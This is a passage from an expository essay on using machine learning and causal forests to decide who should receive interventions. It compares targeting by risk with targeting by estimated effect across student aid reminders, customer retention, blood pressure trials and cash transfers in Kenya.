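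Suppose the college in the invented trial can text only half its students. Texting the part-time students would raise re-enrolment from 46.5 to 52.5 percent. Texting the younger students, who are at higher risk of leaving, would raise it only to 50 percent. The tutorial *Policy Learning I* warns that an analyst has to evaluate a learned rule on new data, because evaluating it on the data used to learn it will overstate its value.

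### The answer has to be in the data

All these methods improve estimation, but Athey says they do little for identification. She predicted in 2019 that machine learning would not fundamentally change the theory of identification. Double machine learning, for example, cannot estimate the effect of price from the hotel's original records, because a model that knows about the festivals predicts every price exactly and leaves no errors to use in the second step.

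Causal trees and forests have the same limit. Athey and Imbens explain how to adapt their trees to data without random assignment, but they assume the analyst has recorded every confounder. Suppose advisers had texted students who seemed keen, and were better at spotting keenness in part-time students. A tree could then estimate a large effect for part-time students even if the text did nothing. Neither honest estimation nor a test set would reveal the mistake.

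In a placebo test, analysts apply the method to a period when the treatment could not have had an effect. If they find one anyway, something is wrong. Athey and Imbens have also proposed re-estimating an effect with many models and reporting how much the estimates vary. An analysis can pass both checks and still miss a confounder, so analysts without an experiment or a natural experiment have to use their knowledge of the setting to argue that they haven't missed one.

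Athey is more hopeful about new data. Online shops often change their algorithms, and each change alters what customers see. Technology firms also run thousands of randomised experiments a year. In a 2012 lecture, Athey showed how to use such experiments to estimate how much an advert gains from a better position on a search page. She and her co-authors also used several hundred restaurant openings and closings to test a model of where people eat lunch.

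### Networks trained in advance

Since 2025, researchers have built neural networks that estimate effects in a new dataset without further training. The networks learn beforehand from simulated data. A program generates a set of equations for how some variables influence one another, then uses them to produce records and calculate the true effect of a treatment. The network has to estimate that effect from the records. After many rounds of this training, a user can give the network real records and get an estimate in one step.

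*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) trains such networks on simulated data that include the outcomes both with and without the treatment for each case, which no real dataset contains. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the networks match or beat leading methods that analysts must refit for each problem. *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation* (November 2026) continues the work on fitting the networks to particular datasets.

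Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do-PFN* that existing methods need experimental data, a known map of what causes what, or an assumption such as the absence of unrecorded confounders. Their network was accurate on simulated cases without being given the map. It still depends on an identifying assumption, which is built into the simulated data used to train it.

Three accounts fit the hotel's original records, with an extra dollar changing occupancy by −0.1, 0 or −0.5 points. If the training data contained these accounts equally often and no others that fit, a network's best estimate on average would be −0.2. A well-designed network would also report a wide uncertainty range. But more nights of the same kind would not move its estimate towards the true −0.1. A different mix of simulated hotels would change the estimate without any new evidence about the real one. Pre-trained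 networks can make estimation faster and perhaps more accurate, but the limit that Athey describes still applies.

In a lecture at Georgetown University in October 2025, Athey focused on a different problem, the choice of outcome. *How AI and Causal Inference Are Changing the Way We Understand Impact* (Yarowsky, 2025) reports that she stressed "picking the right objective" and said that long-term effects are hard to measure. One example was a digital training project for women in Poland. Programmes that seemed effective at first often did little for the women's long-term mobility or their access to better jobs. A causal forest fitted to the early results could estimate the early effects correctly, but training assigned using those estimates could still go to women who would benefit less than others in the long term.

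## Does choosing by effect beat choosing by risk when the two are compared?

Effect-based targeting has beaten risk-based targeting in several experiments, sometimes by a wide margin. In others, the two methods did about equally well, often because the researchers had too little data to tell who would gain most.

### Customers about to leave

Firms commonly predict which customers are most likely to leave and send them a discount. According to Chipman, Athey cited a firm in which the customers at high risk of leaving and the customers on whom the firm's efforts worked best overlapped by only 50 percent. Chipman does not give the size of the groups, so we can't tell how good a guide risk was. If each group contained half the firm's customers, chance would produce a 50 percent overlap, and risk would be useless as a guide. Risk would be a fairly good guide if each group contained a tenth of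 the customers, because chance would then produce an overlap of only 10 percent.

Athey was probably referring to an early version of Ascarza's *Retention Futility* (2018). Ascarza combined machine learning with field experiments at a wireless provider and a membership organisation. She found that the customers most likely to leave were not necessarily the best to target, and that choosing customers by their sensitivity to the offer, whatever their risk of leaving, worked significantly better. In her view, some retention programmes fail because firms send a good offer to the wrong people.

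A firm that chooses customers by effect can still lose money. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* argues that choosing by risk and choosing by effect both ignore how much each customer is worth. Suppose an offer costs $10 per customer. In one group, it retains 10 of every 100 customers who would otherwise be lost, each worth $50, so the firm spends $1,000 to save $500. In another group, the offer makes only 5 more customers per 100 stay, but each is worth $400, so the firm spends $1,000 to save $2,000. The paper's method ranks customers by the profit an offer is expected to add, and in two field experiments it produced significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models.

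### Reminding students to renew their aid

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024) compared the two rules in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, using an experiment on reminders to apply for federal financial aid. American students must apply every year, and many file late. The non-profit ideas42 ran the experiment with the City University of New York. In 2017 it covered 25,167 community-college students who had not renewed their aid by February. A random half received extra texts and emails, and the rest got only the college's usual emails. The reminders raised the share who filed by the 30 June priority deadline from 37 to 43 percent, a gain of 6.4 percentage points. A second round in 2018 produced a gain of 12.1 points, but it left few students without reminders, so the researchers compared targeting rules on the 2017 data.

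The researchers asked what would have happened if the college had reminded only half the students. Because reminders were assigned at random, they could evaluate rules that nobody had followed. Any rule would select some students who had received reminders and pass over some who had not, and the researchers could use the outcomes of these two groups to estimate how well the rule would have worked. They always tested a model on students they had not used to fit it.

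| Who gets reminders | Share who file on time | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% | 0% |
| The half least likely to file | about 38.5% | under a third |
| A random half | about 40% | 50% |
| The half most likely to file | over 41% | over two-thirds |
| The half with the largest effects, by causal forest | 41.2% | 68% |
| The half chosen by a simple model | about 41.7% | about 75% |
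| Everyone | 43.4% | 100% |

The table uses the researchers' estimate of the full gain, 6.9 points, which adjusts for differences between students. The rows for a random half and for the students most likely to file are calculated from the researchers' other figures.

Risk-based targeting did worse than a lottery here. In *A.I. Can Help "Personalize" Policies to Reach the Right People* (Walsh, 2024), Spiess says that if the team had targeted by risk, they would have given priority to students who were unlikely to file, and so "would have been pursuing exactly the wrong people."

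This result supports Athey's argument, but two other rows complicate it. Choosing the students most likely to file, which takes nothing but a prediction, worked about as well as the causal forest. The best rule of all came from a model that consists mostly of a prediction. It first estimates p₀, each student's chance of filing without a reminder. It then assumes that a reminder adds the same amount β to every student's log-odds, where the odds are the chance of filing divided by the chance of not filing:

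log[p₁/(1 − p₁)] = log[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + β.

Here p₁ is the chance of filing with a reminder. Although β is the same for everyone, the gain in percentage points is not. With β = 0.3, for illustration, the gains are:

| Chance of filing without a reminder | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the reminder, in points | 1.6 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

A text message can be enough to prompt a student who is close to filing, but it does little for someone who has no intention of filing or who would file anyway. The simple model therefore first reminds students with a middling chance of filing. Since only 37 percent of students filed unprompted, many in the half more likely to file were probably near the middle too, which would explain why choosing them also worked.

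The causal forest had to estimate this pattern from noisy comparisons among many kinds of student, while the simple model had to estimate little more than β. The simple model's lead is uncertain because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, running from 60 to 77 percent of the full gain for the forest and from 67 to 84 percent for the simple model. The simple model's assumption could also fail elsewhere. When Athey and colleagues simulated students whose responses varied three times as much, the forest did better. A hybrid that used both the predicted baseline and the forest's estimates did nearly as well as the better of the two models in most of the simulations.

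Reminding the likely filers and reminding the unlikely ones both seemed reasonable beforehand, and only the experiment showed that one was much better than the other. The choice had little practical importance in this case because the college could remind everyone. Reminders are cheap, and the researchers found no sign that they discouraged any students.

### When a noisy effect is worse than a good prediction

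The simple model's success illustrates a general objection to targeting by estimated effect. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022), in *Causal Classification*, asked why firms so often use outcome predictions alone to decide whom to treat, and concluded that this can be the better choice. An estimated effect is usually the difference between two predictions, one with the treatment and one without, so it contains the errors of both. A single outcome prediction estimates the wrong quantity, but it may be much less noisy.

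An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose treatment would help Ann by 6 points and Ben by 4, and that Ann's risk is 40 percent and Ben's is 30 percent. Each prediction has a typical error (standard deviation) of 5 points. Their effects differ by only 2 points, and because the estimate of that difference depends on four predictions, its typical error is 10 points. Ranking them by estimated effect therefore puts Ann first only 58 percent of the time. Their risks differ by 10 points, and the estimate of that difference has a typical error of 7 points, so ranking them by estimated risk puts Ann first 92 percent of the time.

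If Ben were the one who gained more, ranking by risk would be wrong 92 percent of the time. The low noise helps only if risk and effect rise together, or if the analyst knows that they move in opposite directions and can reverse the ranking. Fernández-Loría and Provost accept this, and find that outcome prediction should do better when outcomes and effects are correlated, when data on one of the two conditions are scarce, or when a different cut-off can correct part of the bias. They report that outcome models did very well at identifying the people an advert would influence in a real online advertising application. They conclude that some organisations could choose well without any data on how people behave when treated.

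According to a related paper, *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021), models built to estimate effects and models built to make good decisions should in theory lead to equally good decisions with unlimited data, because someone who knew every effect exactly would choose perfectly.

The objection weakens the case for using an effect model on a small trial. But an agency that targets by risk still needs evidence about effects, because it is relying on a belief about how risk and effect are related, and in New York the natural belief was wrong.

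### Blood pressure and health insurance

Doctors usually give priority to patients at high risk. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023), in *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach*, compared this approach with choosing by effect. They combined two trials that randomly assigned a total of 10,672 participants to a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) target of below 120 or below 140. The outcome was whether the patient had a heart attack, stroke or similar event within three years.

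The risk rule selected everyone whose blood pressure was at least 130 for intensive treatment. The benefit rule selected everyone for whom a causal forest estimated a positive effect. Intensive treatment prevented events in 1.65 percent of the patients chosen by risk and 9.36 percent of those chosen by benefit. When the risk rule used a standard ten-year risk score instead of blood pressure, its figure rose only to 2.23 percent.

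The size of this advantage is hard to believe. Across both trials, 9.3 percent of patients on standard treatment had an event, compared with 7.7 percent on intensive treatment, an average benefit of 1.6 points. The benefit rule selected 8,563 people, or 80 percent of the participants. If they gained 9.36 points on average, the other 20 percent must have been harmed by about 30 points for the overall average to be 1.6. Harm that large is hard to reconcile with the fact that fewer than one patient in ten had an event at all. Chance patterns in the data may have inflated the estimate, although the researchers took steps to prevent this, and they call for further research to validate the approach. Until someone tests the rule on new patients, the study is better evidence that risk and benefit differ than of how much a hospital would gain by switching.

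*The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes a later analysis of an Oregon experiment with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. The original researchers had found no significant average effect on blood pressure. Inoue and co-authors used causal forests to identify a group whose blood pressure did improve. They were mostly people who had previously spent little or nothing on health care, so a model that measured need by past medical spending would have ranked them last. For depression, the insurance helped most among older people who already had extensive physical or mental health problems. The people who benefit most from a programme can therefore differ depending on which outcome an agency wants to improve.

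### Five trials compared

A single experiment may be unusual, and researchers may be more likely to publish one in which the common practice fails. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, applied both rules to five randomised trials. The treatments were grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, a liquorice solution against sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for chronic headaches, and small kindergarten classes in Tennessee.

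In most of the trials, though not the one on job training, people at higher risk seemed to gain more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain. Risk-based targeting tended to do better than choosing at random, but the difference was not clear in any single trial. Effect-based targeting clearly beat risk-based targeting only in the trial of small classes. It looked better for job training, but the difference could have been due to chance. In the other three trials, the researchers could not tell which rule did better. They concluded that the trials had too few participants, or too little information about them, for a model to learn who would benefit.

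Sharma and Wilder then simulated a much better model by ranking people partly on their actual outcomes, which no agency could know in advance. In this simulation, effect-based targeting beat risk-based targeting in all five trials. The simulation probably exaggerates the advantage, because it counts someone who did well by luck as someone the treatment helped. It suggests what an agency might gain from much better estimates, but the results with real data show that current trials are far from providing them.

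The researchers also tested biased data by deleting up to 40 percent of the records, removing treated people who had apparently gained most and untreated people for whom treatment would apparently have done least. In the simulations, ranking people by effects estimated from the biased data still raised total welfare at least as much as ranking them by risk. They therefore argue that agencies should make more use of ordinary administrative records, even without a trial. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since they tested only one artificial kind of bias, and bias can be severe enough to reverse the sign of an effect, as a confounder did in Athey's hotel example.

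### Should the neediest come first?

So far, a "better" rule has meant one that produces a larger total gain. But a government may care more about a small gain for a very poor family than a larger gain for a better-off family, so it might choose by need instead.

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, studied this choice in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave poor households cash with no conditions. According to a project summary of the same name, each household received about $1,000, and the experiment covered 653 villages. The researchers had data on 4,749 eligible households. They predicted how poor each household would be without the money and how much the money would raise its consumption, using facts that a government could easily collect. They then compared the half predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most.

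The poorest half of households consumed 45 percent less per person than the half that would gain most, but the transfer raised consumption 64 percent more in the latter group. Large households and those headed by middle-aged adults tended to gain more, while households headed by the young or the old were more often among the poorest. Households that had applied for a loan in the past year also tended to gain more, which suggests that some families had good uses for money but could not borrow it.

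To weigh need against impact, a policymaker has to decide how much more a dollar is worth to a poorer household. Suppose one family lives on $1 per person per day and would gain 10 cents from a transfer, while another lives on $2 and would gain 30 cents. A policymaker who values every cent equally would choose the second family, and so would one who thinks a cent is worth twice as much to the first family because it lives on half as much. Choosing the first family makes sense only if a cent is worth more than three times as much to it.

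Haushofer and colleagues repeated this kind of calculation with the Kenyan data and a range of preferences. Even a policymaker with quite strong preferences for redistribution would choose at least as many households from the half that gained most as from the poorest half. In the published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that choosing by poverty alone is unattractive in this setting unless the policymaker's preferences are "extremely redistributive". Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly and sat on its board at the time of the working paper, but the comparison is about who should receive the money, not whether the programme works.

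Sharma and Wilder asked a similar question of their five trials. Where targeting by effect worked at all, targeting by risk was generally better only if a policymaker valued a gain to someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much as the same gain to someone at the 25th. But with the data the trials provided, targeting by risk did at least as well in the Indian and sore-throat trials, even when gains to higher-risk people counted no more than gains to others.

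These calculations assume that help is valuable only for the outcomes it produces. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that households might agree to this standard if they had to choose a policy before knowing how poor they would be or how much they would gain. Others may hold that the worst-off have a claim to help even when it does less for them and the total gain would be larger elsewhere. It is also hard to defend passing over a family that can't make good use of the money because of old age or discrimination. Sharma and Wilder accept that a policymaker who holds such views may be right to target vulnerability directly.

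An agency with more than one programme can apply a different rule to each. Haushofer and colleagues suggest giving cash to the households that gain most from it and working to remove whatever prevents the poorest from benefiting. Athey and colleagues likewise propose using estimated effects to find the people a programme fails to help and design something better for them. For the New York students least likely to file, that might be an appointment with an adviser who fills in the form with them.
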